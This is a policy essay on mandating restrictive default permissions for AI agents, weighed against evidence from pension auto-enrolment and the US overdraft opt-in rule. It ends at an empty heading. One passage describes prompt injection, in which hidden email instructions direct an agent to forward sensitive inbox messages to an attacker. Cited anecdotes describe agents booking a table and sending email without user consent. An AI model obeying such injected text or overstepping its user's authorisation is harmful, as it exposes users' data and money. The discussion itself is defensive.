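# Whether regulators should mandate restrictive defaults for AI agent access

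## What an AI agent can reach, and what a default setting does

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things, rather than only answer questions. To act, it needs access, meaning the accounts, files, devices and functions it can read or use. Its maker ships it with defaults, the settings that apply unless the user changes them. A legislature or regulator could require restrictive defaults, which give the agent less access or freedom to act than the user could choose to allow. Unlike a ban, this requirement would still let the user change the settings.

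### One agent and its settings

A ChatGPT Pro subscriber in the United States might set up a dot, OpenAI's personal agent, connect an email account and a calendar, let the dot browse the web with saved logins, and add a payment card. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Before the dot can do any of this, someone has to make several decisions about what it may access and do.

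- What the agent may read: the whole inbox or part of it, one calendar or all of them, which websites. For its ChatGPT agent tool, OpenAI advises users to enable only the apps that the current task needs, and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything."
- What it may change. Sending a message, moving a meeting, deleting a file and altering who can see a document are all separate powers.
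- Which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four levels for the apps a user connects. At the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything; at the loosest, it performs any supported action without further prompts. Purchases have their own procedure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card each time, then confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan.
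- How long access lasts. A dot that has the user's approval to sign in to a website stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A ChatGPT task that responds to new Gmail messages stops only when the user pauses it, deletes it or disconnects the account, as OpenAI explains.
- What the system records. Each Wallet approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, and OpenAI logs all app calls on its compliance platform for enterprise customers.

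Administrators make some of these choices for users. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that dots become available in eligible Enterprise workspaces starting November 18, 2026 unless an administrator opts out, so if the administrator does nothing, the default applies to the whole workspace. Some settings also do less than their names suggest. Lowering an app's permission level changes when ChatGPT asks for permission, but OpenAI notes that it does not disconnect the app or revoke access the user has already granted.

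Early accounts of agent failures mostly involve an agent taking one step more than its user wanted. In the opinion piece *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026), who heads an AI governance organisation, retells the case of an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee. Another investor said Instinct had sent an email in her name without consulting her. These are press anecdotes, and nobody has compared them with the number of errands that went well. Vogel also cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59, which suggests that what the system records is more important than it first appears.

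### Controls, and the attack they have to withstand

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. It protects people only if they read it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that some users may click through prompts passively, creating an illusion of oversight. The decline in attention that comes with repeated prompts is usually called approval fatigue.

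A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can affect, and it works without the user's attention. For instance, an agent in a sandbox might edit copies of files and have no access to the open internet. Least privilege, an older security principle, gives a program only the access its task needs. It is awkward to apply to agents because a long task needs different permissions at different steps. The Forum's brief discusses granting each permission when a task requires it and revoking it straight afterwards, but acknowledges that this suits recurring jobs badly. An agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day would need to regain its access each time.

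Security specialists worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in content the agent reads. This is possible because the agent does not clearly separate its user's instructions from the outside text it processes. In the Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker.

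That theft requires three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The subscriber's dot could have all three, since it can read the inbox, take in web pages and strangers' mail, and send messages. Removing any one blocks this form of the attack. The agent could process mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. A maker could ship each of those limits switched on or off by default. Better models do not yet make that choice unimportant. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI claims only that its safeguards make an attack through a web page less likely, and accepts that some risk remains. The damage from a successful injection then depends largely on what the agent could reach.

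### Why people stay with defaults

Lawmakers like defaults because people tend to keep them. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, a law review article on consumer protection, calls a default "sticky" when more people stay with an option because it is the default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets comparing opt-in designs (off until the user turns them on) with opt-out designs (on until the user turns them off). Defaults had a considerable effect on average, but its size varied widely between studies. They group the explanations for this effect into ease (effort), endorsement (advice) and endowment (loss).

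To change a default, people have to know the setting exists and then make the effort to change it. They also put the decision off, and Willis notes that they do so more when the choice looks difficult or the stakes look high. Confusion also keeps people at the default. In one study Willis cites, well-educated internet users with privacy concerns tried out tools for refusing online tracking. None managed to opt out as far as they wanted, but most believed they had. Agent permissions leave similar room for error because there are separate controls for the app, the individual account and the company that holds the data.

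People also read a default as advice from whoever set it. They may assume a well-meaning expert picked it, even if a self-interested firm did, or the choice was based on information that is now out of date. The effect depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues point to a study in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice. A user who finds "send without asking" already switched on could reasonably conclude that the maker considers it safe. A legally required "off" would instead carry the authority of the government, which users may or may not trust.

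The third mechanism is that the default tends to become the point from which people measure gains and losses, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Restricting an agent to drafts feels like giving something up if it could already send email, while letting a draft-only agent send feels like taking a risk. Willis adds that people blame themselves more for a bad result when they changed a setting than when they left it alone. The investor with the $200 fee would presumably have felt worse had he switched on automatic booking himself.

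In the pooled studies, defaults had larger effects where advice or loss seemed to be at work, while effort made no detectable difference. But most of the studies did not measure these mechanisms directly, so two trained coders judged from each study's design which ones it probably triggered. Few of the experiments varied how hard it was to opt out of the default, though real rules differ widely on this. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The null result on effort is therefore weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

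With AI agents, effort can push people out of a restrictive default. An employee whose company enrols new staff in a pension stays enrolled by doing nothing. Someone whose agent asks before every action has to answer every prompt, and can stop the prompts with a single click on "Always allow", where the maker offers it. A default that leaves the inbox unconnected requires much less effort to keep, at least until the user wants something done with email. Findings from pensions and organ donation may therefore apply to defaults that leave accounts unconnected but not to defaults that rely on prompts. The maker's interests also matter. Willis argues that firms that oppose a default and control the screen where people opt out can undermine every mechanism that would otherwise keep people in it.

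### Four things a regulator can do

Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, asks three questions about any rule of contract law: whether the parties may change it, what applies if they say nothing, and what they must do to change it. Another option is to require everyone to choose, which Willis distinguishes from setting a default. A regulator dealing with agents therefore has four instruments, though people tend to confuse them in public debate.

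A regulator can set the default for what an agent may do. For example, a law might say that an agent newly connected to an inbox can read and draft emails but cannot send them until the user turns sending on, which the user can do immediately.

A law can set the switching rule, which governs how a user may leave a default: who may ask, how often, and with what steps. Ayres calls these "altering rules". OpenAI already has some of its own. Its account-wide permission menu omits the level that removes all prompts, so a user who wants that level has to look for it under an individual app or account. But the card for approving a single action sometimes also offers "Always allow". A law could leave the default unchanged and keep standing permissions off that card, so that users could grant them only in the settings menu. Ayres distinguishes switching rules that prevent mistakes, for example by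 making people show that they understand the change, from rules that deliberately impede switching. Rules that impede switching create what Ayres calls a "quasi-mandatory" rule, which differs little from a ban in practice if the obstacle is high enough.

A regulator can require users to choose the agent's level of access before they finish setup. The options might be reading only, asking before each change, and acting alone, with none selected in advance. No user would then grant wide access just by leaving a default in place. But users would have to choose before they had seen the agent do anything, which is a poor time to ask them.

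A regulator can also ban a setting outright. For example, a law could prohibit any mode in which an agent spends money without the user approving each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet as launched would comply. However, Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users over time to let the agent make purchases on its own, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The ban would rule that out even for people who understood the risk and wanted the convenience.

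### What a mandated default has to achieve

A mandated restrictive default changes outcomes mainly for people who would have kept a permissive setting through inertia and who now keep the restrictive one for the same reason. Some of them avoid a leaked inbox, while others lose help they would have valued. Users who would have picked the restrictive setting anyway gain little except saved effort, and those who knowingly want wide access will switch and lose some time. Whether the rule does more good than harm therefore depends on how many people keep the default, how serious the harms it prevents are, and how much useful work it blocks. It also depends on who opts out, since Willis warns that they may be the people the default would have helped most. The rule can also reduce competition if it burdens small makers more than large ones or gives platforms a reason to shut out rivals' agents.

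Four groups have a stake in how much an AI agent can access. For users, Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's early assurance that "you're always in control" and argues that the data these tools collect may become a target for exploitation. Users also benefit from access, and Vogel grants that an assistant can transform life for people with caregiving duties or a disability. Agent makers reply that tight limits remove much of what makes an agent useful, a trade-off that the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to weigh case by case. App and platform owners, including banks and shops, say they must decide which outside software operates in their systems. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has refused entry to unvetted agents, while the White House adviser David Sacks counters that customers shared the data willingly.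 Third parties, such as people whose messages are in the user's inbox, can object that they never agreed to an agent reading their words and have no setting to change. They are the hardest group to protect with a default that the user alone can switch off. Ayres treats this kind of harm to outsiders as a reason to make switching harder or, if the harm is serious enough, to make the rule mandatory.

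## Automatic pension enrolment: how strongly defaults hold

Much of the confidence in defaults comes from American workplace pensions, where economists can compare payroll records from before and after a rule changed. In a 401(k) plan, employees pay part of their salary into a retirement account, and the employer often adds a contribution (the match). Traditionally, employees had to sign up themselves. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up, and they can leave or change the terms at any time. This default starts people saving, while a restrictive default limits what an AI agent can access, but both rely on people leaving a setting alone.

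### One company before and after

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a Fortune 500 company in health care and insurance. From 1 April 1998, the company enrolled every new hire in its retirement plan at 3% of pay and invested the contributions in a money market fund, which is low-risk but has low returns. New hires could opt out or change the rate or fund at any time. Staff who had joined earlier still had to fill out a form or phone the plan's record keeper to enrol. The matching rules and the choice of funds stayed the same.

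The main comparison is between people hired in the year before the change and people hired in the year after, both observed 3 to 15 months after they joined the company. The share saving in the plan was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later, automatically enrolled group. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same date, which could have affected the result. To check, Madrian and Shea compared two earlier groups of employees who all had to sign up for themselves, one of which had become eligible sooner. Participation was almost identical in the two groups, at 49.4% and 48.7%, so the waiting period probably explains very little of the difference.

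About 61% of new hires also kept both the default 3% contribution rate and the default money market fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier staff had chosen. Lower-paid employees were more likely to keep these defaults, with 74% of those earning under $20,000 doing so, against 30% of those earning in the $70,000s. Participation rose most among the groups that had been least likely to sign up. It went from 22% to 81% among black employees and from 43% to 88% among white employees.

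The default also seems to have lowered some savers' contributions. If it had only turned non-savers into savers at 3%, about 53% of new hires would have been at that rate. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one new hire in eight saved at 3% but would otherwise have joined at another rate, usually a higher one. Average contributions among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Multiplying these by the participation rates shows that the average across all staff, including non-savers, rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes the journal version's warning that, in simulations, automatic enrolment could leave employees with less in their 401(k)s after a few years than a plan that made them decide for themselves.

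A legal default for agents could have the same side effect. Suppose the law let a newly connected agent read and draft emails but not send them. Some users who would otherwise have left their inbox unconnected might assume that regulators consider this level of access safe, and accept it. The rule would then expose these users to more risk, while still protecting people who would otherwise have let the agent send emails.

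### What is left after people change jobs

In the United States, the SECURE 2.0 Act now requires most 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 to enrol eligible employees automatically and raise their savings rate over time, unless they opt out. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined how much such policies add to retirement savings once people have had years to respond. Choi and Laibson had worked on several of the early studies that found large effects.

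Choi and colleagues used records from nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (the savings rate rises by one percentage point a year unless the employee objects), or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they estimated the money still in the retirement system when the job ended, then calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced it. The table shows the increase in that rate, in percentage points of income, as each correction is added.

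| What the estimate takes into account | Enrolment only | Escalation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of behaviour, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| First year, with actual acceptance of escalation | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Five years of behaviour | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

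Averaged over the nine firms, the gain drops from 2.6 points to 0.6. This is partly because employees in the comparison group, who had to sign up for themselves, later did so and raised their contributions faster than those who started at the default. Job changes also reduced the gain, because many employees left before the employer's contributions fully belonged to them, and on average 42% of balances were cashed out when a job ended. For automatic enrolment on its own, withdrawals account for more than half of the total drop.

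Employees did not choose some of those withdrawals. During the period studied, an employer could close a departing worker's account without consent if it held less than $1,000, and nearly all of that money left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment created many such accounts. The default got people into the plans, but this separate rule for departing workers undid a good part of its effect. Choi and colleagues suggest making retirement money harder to withdraw after a job ends, which would restrict people's choices in a way the original default did not.

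The results for automatic contribution increases are more relevant to AI agents. Across 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. An earlier study put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. In plans run by the investment firm Vanguard, acceptance stayed at 60% or more. Choi and colleagues suggest that the increases may have been more noticeable to employees in their own sample. If so, people are less likely to keep a default that repeatedly draws their attention, as permission prompts do.

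The sample is only nine firms, and the calculation assumes that people who leave will behave the same way at their next employer. Even with these limits, the remaining gain from automatic enrolment is still about a fifth of what the comparison group saved. The short-run effect also appeared at other firms. Soon after the opt-out deadline, the share of staff saving at the default rate was 68 percentage points higher at one firm, 64 at another and 30 at a third.

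A regulator who counted only how many users keep a restrictive setting would therefore be measuring the equivalent of pension participation. The harm prevented depends on what else those users do. Someone might leave an agent's inbox access off and then paste the same emails into it, or install a second agent with looser settings. But the pension results may understate the benefit of restrictive defaults in one respect, because the gap between the groups narrowed as late savers caught up, whereas the theft of emails can't be undone. Even if a default only delays wide access by six months, users are less exposed during that time.

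### How large default effects are elsewhere

Researchers compare defaults in different fields by converting results to a common scale, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used an arcsine version, whose standard form is d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. Here p₁ is the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default, and p₂ is the share when they have to ask for it.

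The same effect size (d) can mean different numbers of percentage points, depending on the starting share. A d of 0.68 could mean that the share choosing an option rises from 33% to 67%, or from 5% to 29%. Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average d of 0.68 across 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points. By the formula behind the 0.68 examples, the rise from 37% to 86% in Madrian and Shea's study is a d of about 1.07, well above the average.

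The average of 27 points would be a poor forecast for any one rule. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment, though Jachimowicz and colleagues offer this only as speculation. Another review, *Effectiveness of clinician-directed default nudges*, found inconsistent results for defaults aimed at clinicians. In three trials, a default of ten opioid tablets cut the use of large packs by an average of 14 points, but the margin of error ranged from a 51-point cut to a 23-point increase.

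Researchers have also argued over whether published studies exaggerate the effects of nudges in general. Nudges are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open and barely alter its cost. They include defaults, reminders and simpler letters. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an overall effect of d = 0.43, which would move an evenly balanced choice by about 21 percentage points.

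But researchers are more likely to write up studies that find an effect, and journals are more likely to publish them. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with models that estimate how many weak results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, or about two points. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The data were about equally compatible with no average effect and with some effect. Using only the most precise result from each study raised the figure to 0.23, but the range still began at zero.

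This is weaker evidence against defaults than it looks. The group is broad. *Nudging to move*, a review of nudges for physical activity, describes it as covering both pre-selected options and measures like a five-cent tax on shopping bags. The reanalysis also found that effects varied widely within the group, so a low average could hide some large ones. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, a blog reply to critics, Maier's team wrote that they had not shown every nudge to be ineffective, and that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in the title. The methods blog Data Colada used the Mertens paper to attack meta-analysis itself, calling the paper typical of the genre. The dispute continues, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* returned to the same 447 effects in September 2026.

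Meta-analyses of defaults alone look more reliable. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, larger effects were underreported, though they advise caution because the results varied so much. A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates an effect size of 0.58 for defaults, but from only 14 effects and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00.

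Government trials provide the cleanest test of publication bias. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the complete trial records, published or not, of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for public agencies. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in 26 journal papers, but by 1.4 points in 126 government trials covering over 23 million people. Small experiments produce more flukes, and the typical journal experiment had 484 people in each treatment group, against about 10,000 in the government trials. In the paper's journal version, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

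The 1.4-point figure covers letters, emails and reminders, so it is a mistake to cite it as the real-world effect of defaults, as people sometimes do. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of the comparison, and the two units had run only one such trial, because agencies can rarely change a default. The figure does give a reason to discount small published experiments on defaults and to put more weight on records like those from the 401(k) plans, which cover whole cohorts of staff. On that evidence, a default can have a very large immediate effect but a much smaller effect on the policy's goal.

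### Organ donation: the record and the result

Organ donation is the most famous example of a default, but its headline figures measure how many people are signed up as donors, not how many donate. Johnson and Goldstein compared opt-in and opt-out countries in 2003. According to a summary by Jachimowicz and colleagues, the percentage signed up was in the high nineties under opt-out and in the tens under opt-in. These findings seem to have influenced decisions to move to opt-out, as Argentina, Uruguay, Chile and Wales all did between 2005 and 2015.

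Those percentages count people recorded as willing to donate, not transplants, and in an opt-out country they include everyone who has never thought about it. A transplant also requires a death that leaves the organs usable, a hospital able to retrieve them and, in many countries, relatives who do not refuse. Changing the default does not affect the first two conditions. It may make the third harder to meet, because relatives can learn something about a person's wishes from a signed donor card but very little from an opt-out form that was never filled in. The gap in registrations is therefore a poor guide to how many more people will receive a kidney.

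Johnson and Goldstein's experiment is more useful for judging regulation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports that 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose with nothing selected in advance. Apparently most people were willing to donate, and the opt-in default had been holding the number down. Requiring a choice produced nearly as many donors as opt-out, and it also recorded what each person wanted.

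The same comparison would be worth running on agent settings before any law fixed them. If most users who had to choose picked limited access, a restrictive default would match what they want and save them a step. If most picked wide access, the default would restrict people who hadn't asked for protection, and regulators would have to justify it by harm that users underestimate or harm to others.

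### When people keep a default

Defaults hold best where people have no settled view. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, the kinds of employees who had been most likely to join the plan unprompted were also the most likely to move off the default terms once the company enrolled everyone. Of the four firms that Choi and colleagues studied for enrolment alone, the one with the highest default rate saw the smallest first-year gain, mainly because its staff already saved a lot. Few people have an opinion on how long an agent should stay signed in to a website. But someone who installs an agent to deal with email has already decided that it should read email, and will soon change a default that blocks this.

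Whether people keep a default also depends on how the effort of switching compares with what they gain by it. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which a switching cost of $250 helps to explain why so many employees keep the default. That sum is modest next to a pension, but it is enough to deter new hires when they gain little by acting this month and can always act next month. With AI agents, effort can instead lead users to abandon a restrictive default, because answering prompts may take more effort than switching them off.

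The pension studies also cover a setting where nobody was working against the default. The company that Madrian and Shea studied had chosen automatic enrolment itself, even though every extra saver would cost it matching money after a year. By contrast, banks under the US overdraft rule of 2010 had an incentive to move customers off the default, as did many app companies once Apple made them ask before tracking iPhone users. Agent makers are likely to be more like the banks, because an agent that can do more is easier to sell. Pension figures are therefore a reasonable guide for settings that neither the user nor the maker cares much about, such as how long a login lasts. For permission to send, buy or delete, they probably overstate how many users would keep the default.

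## The US overdraft rule of 2010: a required default that banks worked against

When a payment would take a bank account below zero, the bank can refuse it or cover the shortfall with an overdraft. By the 2000s many American banks covered card payments automatically and charged a fee each time. In 2009 the Federal Reserve reversed that default by requiring banks to get a customer's consent before charging these fees. Banks stood to lose fee income from customers who kept the new default, whereas employers that automatically enrol staff in a pension want them to stay enrolled.

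### What the rule required

From 1 July 2010 for new accounts and 15 August for existing ones, a bank could charge an overdraft fee on a cash withdrawal or a one-off debit card payment only if the customer had opted in. Without that consent, the bank could still let the transaction through, but only for free, so in practice banks declined it. The rule did not cover cheques or recurring payments. Willis explains that customers had told regulators they wanted these paid, because such payments often cover rent or a mortgage and because a bounced cheque, unlike a declined card, brings fees of its own.

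Regulators cited the pension studies as evidence that customers would stay with the default, and they wrote switching rules to support it. To switch, a customer had to take an active step, such as ticking a box or agreeing by phone. The bank first had to give a separate notice stating the fee and any cheaper alternatives, and afterwards it had to confirm in writing that the customer could change back. It also had to offer the same account terms to customers who kept the default. However, a single consent covered every later payment.

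### What a fee cost, and who paid it

Before the rule, the average fee was $27 and the median card overdraft was $20. Willis treats this as a one-week loan of $20, which gives an annual interest rate of (27 ÷ 20) × (365 ÷ 7), or about 7,000%. An overdraft line of credit, which many banks also offered, typically cost 18%. Many loans were shorter still, since the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB 2014) found that more than half of customers who overdrew were back above zero within three days. Fees then rose, and by 2012 the median at the 33 largest institutions was $34, according to Kim (2013), in *Customers Lose Big on Bank Overdraft Fees*.

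Customers paid an estimated $20 billion in 2009 for overdrafts on cards and cash withdrawals. Banks said this income helped fund free accounts, but most of it came from a small share of customers. At banks that the federal deposit insurer studied in 2006, the 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90% of all overdraft fees. Consumerist's *Frequent Overdrafters Spend $450 More In Fees Each Year* (2017) reports that the typical frequent overdrafter had an average end-of-day balance below $350, compared with more than $1,550 for the typical customer who did not overdraw. A bank therefore needed consent from only a small group to keep most of its fee income.

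### How many customers left the default

The best data come from CFPB (2013), which examined large, unnamed banks that do not represent the whole market. At the banks that offered the choice, 16.1% of all accounts had opted in at the end of 2011, compared with 22.3% of accounts opened that year.

Overall, 84% of accounts stayed in the default, so it held about as well as automatic pension enrolment. But most account holders rarely or never overdraw, and the setting made little difference to them. The results look different when the CFPB's figures separate customers by how often they overdrew or had a payment returned unpaid for lack of funds in the first half of 2010.

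| Overdrafts and returned payments, January to June 2010 | Share of accounts | Opted in by December 2010 | Change in half-yearly fees, opted in | Change in half-yearly fees, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | – | – |
| 1–3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | +$28 | −$20 |
| 4–10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | +$6 | −$114 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | −$107 | −$453 |
| All accounts | 100% | 15.2% | +$8 | −$12 |

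The heaviest overdrafters were about four times as likely to opt in as people who had never run short, but they made up only about 9% of the accounts that opted in. About 60% of those accounts had no overdraft or returned payment in that half-year. Both percentages come from multiplying the shares in the table.

Opt-in rates also varied widely between banks. Among the heaviest overdrafters, the rate averaged 65.6% at the two banks where it was highest and 16.2% at the two where it was lowest. By 2012, customers at some banks were opting in on more than half of new accounts. A trade association for community banks reported a rate of about 60% among members that offered the coverage, although 41% of the banks it surveyed refused card payments when the account was short of money. Differences between the banks' customers are probably too small to explain a fourfold gap. It seems more likely that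 some banks pushed customers to opt in much harder than others did.

### How banks obtained consent

Willis collected examples of how banks pushed customers to opt in to overdraft coverage. Banks mailed stamped cards that needed only a tick, added a consent button to cash machines, and stationed staff beside the machines to persuade customers in person. They also phoned frequent overdrafters at home. Some blocked online banking until the customer clicked yes or no, and the rule expressly allowed banks to require the same choice from anyone opening an account. Customers who faced either requirement could not keep the default by doing nothing.

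Banks could also seek consent before the rule took effect, which let them present the new default as a loss of protection, as in one advertisement that used the words "Don't lose." A bank employee said that almost all customers opted in when told this would keep their accounts exactly as they were. Some banks gave only customers who opted in until the end of the day to cover a shortfall, which Willis considers a clear breach of the requirement to offer equal terms.

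Surveys suggest that many people consented for poor reasons. Nearly half of those who said they had opted in did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a declined-card fee that did not exist, and almost two-thirds wanted to avoid bouncing cheques, which the default did not affect. Consumer groups that favoured tighter rules published these results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

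Others did not know that they had consented. In spring 2012, the Pew Center on the States surveyed people who had paid an overdraft fee on a card payment or cash withdrawal in the past year. Over half did not believe they had opted in, and another 8% were unsure. Some had probably forgotten ticking a box or agreeing by phone two years earlier. Willis doubts that people underreported opting in, because nearly all the publicity had urged them to opt in. Even with a generous allowance for forgetting, many customers were paying for a service they did not know they had.

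### Willis's case against relying on defaults

Willis builds on this evidence to argue that the forces that usually keep people in a default, such as effort and the dislike of losses, depend on how the choice is presented. A bank that designs the form can make staying in the default as much work as leaving it. It can also announce a deadline, describe the default as the loss, and tell customers that most people opt in. In Willis's account, the bank will focus this effort on the customers who bring in the most revenue, and with overdrafts those are the people the fees hurt most. The customers regulators most wanted to protect therefore leave the default at the highest rate, while lawmakers can claim to have acted.

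Willis expects a firm to undermine a default when it strongly opposes the default and can reach people while they are deciding, and when those people find the choice confusing and have no settled preference. Pension savers are often confused and undecided too, so the main difference from overdrafts is the firm's motive. Sweden's pension system supports this. The government ran the process for choosing a fund, but private fund companies advertised so heavily that many savers left the cheap default fund, often for the most expensive ones. This suggests that firms can undo a default without controlling the form people use to choose.

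A 2009 law also required American credit card issuers to get consent before charging for spending over the limit, but other provisions effectively capped those charges at $35 a month. Unlike the banks, most issuers decided the income was no longer worth the trouble of persuading customers to consent. Willis concludes that when firms oppose a default, lawmakers also need to regulate the product itself. Later theoretical work suggests that a default may fail even when the firm is less aggressive. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue that when a choice is hard to understand, people may leave a default without informing themselves, so complexity does not always keep them in it.

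### What the default did for people who stayed

The same data also suggest that the rule saved many heavy overdrafters a lot of money without prohibiting anything. About 55% of the heaviest overdrafters kept the default, and their fees fell by an average of $453 in six months. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because an unusually bad half-year tends to be followed by a better one. Fees also fell by $107 for heavy overdrafters who opted in. The CFPB subtracts this drop and estimates a net saving of $347, or 49%. This may still be too high, since customers who expected to keep overdrawing had more reason to opt in. The estimate also leaves out any other borrowing that people turned to when their cards were declined.

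Opting in was not necessarily a mistake. Regulators allowed it because a few people might need an important payment to go through and have no other way to make it. Willis accepts that a customer swayed by marketing may still end up with the right account, but points to records showing that most people had cheaper money available on the day they overdrew, on a credit card or in another account. *Behavioral Law and Economics and Bank Overdraft Protection*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, questions whether the overdraft rule shows a need for more aggressive intervention.

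One industry estimate found that total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, which Willis counts as evidence of failure. That total includes fees on cheques and recurring payments, which the rule did not cover, so the estimate understates the effect on card fees. The CFPB's account data are better evidence. They show that the default protected about half of the people it was meant for, and that whether a customer was protected depended heavily on their bank.

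### What a stricter switching rule would have changed

Ayres's theory of altering rules can be used to identify what the regulators left undone. Any obstacle to leaving a default wastes the time of people who have good reason to leave, so lawmakers should add one only to prevent mistakes or harm. To prevent mistakes, Ayres considers testing people's understanding, making them stop and think, requiring clear wording, and letting them reverse the decision. He also proposes "altering penalties", which punish a party for leaving a default by a method the law disfavours.

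The overdraft rule required banks to give customers a clear notice and let them reverse their choice, but it did not require anyone to check that customers understood. It also did not limit how often a bank could ask. US tax rules let a tax preparer ask clients only once for permission to use their tax information for marketing. A similar limit on banks would have removed the reason nearly half of those who opted in gave for doing so, which was to stop the requests. A ban on compulsory yes-or-no screens would have restored the default for new customers and online users. It would have done less for people who banked in person, and Willis thinks they included many of the frequent overdrafters who opted in.

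Asking for consent before each overdraft, with the fee on the screen, would have gone much further. One industry consultant predicted that it would "effectively kill overdraft services". Some banks already did this at their own cash machines. It is harder at a shop till, because the bank cannot always predict whether a payment will overdraw the account when it settles, and frequent warnings cause approval fatigue. An altering penalty, such as voiding any consent that a bank obtained through a sales call and making the bank refund the fees, would not depend on the customer's attention.

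Willis doubts that rules on switching out of the default would have been enough on their own. Obstacles to opting in burden the people who do so anyway, including those the rule was supposed to help, and US free-speech law restricts what the government can do about persuasive marketing. In August 2017 the CFPB tried a milder approach and published four prototype consent forms, which JD Supra's *CFPB Unveils Disclosure Forms in Response to Overutilization of Overdraft Fees* describes as one-page designs meant to explain the costs better. However, a salesperson may already have persuaded a customer to opt in before the customer sees a form.

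### Overdraft fees up to 2026

Later policy focused on overdraft fees. In 2022 Citi abolished its fees, and Bank of America cut its fee from $35 to $10 after a critical CFPB report. The CFPB then adopted a $5 cap for large banks and credit unions, which it expected to save customers up to $5 billion a year, according to Raw Story's *Banks cheer as Trump admin helps them cash in on Americans' empty* (2026). Congress repealed the cap in May 2025, before it took effect. The repeal did not change the opt-in requirement.

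Overdraft fee income reached a record low in early 2025 and has climbed since. Gandel and Gillison (2026) report in *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* that banks collected $1.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the most in four years but still well below the peak. A consumer advocate they interviewed ties the rise to the weakening of the CFPB under President Trump. Economists also see signs that households are running short of money, so weaker oversight is probably only part of the explanation. Banks still differ widely, as First-Citizens has tripled its overdraft revenue since early 2025 while Citi charges no overdraft fees.

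The politics are also unsettled. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, members of both parties criticised overdraft fees, but Republicans disagreed about whether banks or customers were to blame (Sanneh, 2026, *Overdraft fees take bipartisan heat at affordability hearing*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and say they will scrutinise how the CFPB oversees banks.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

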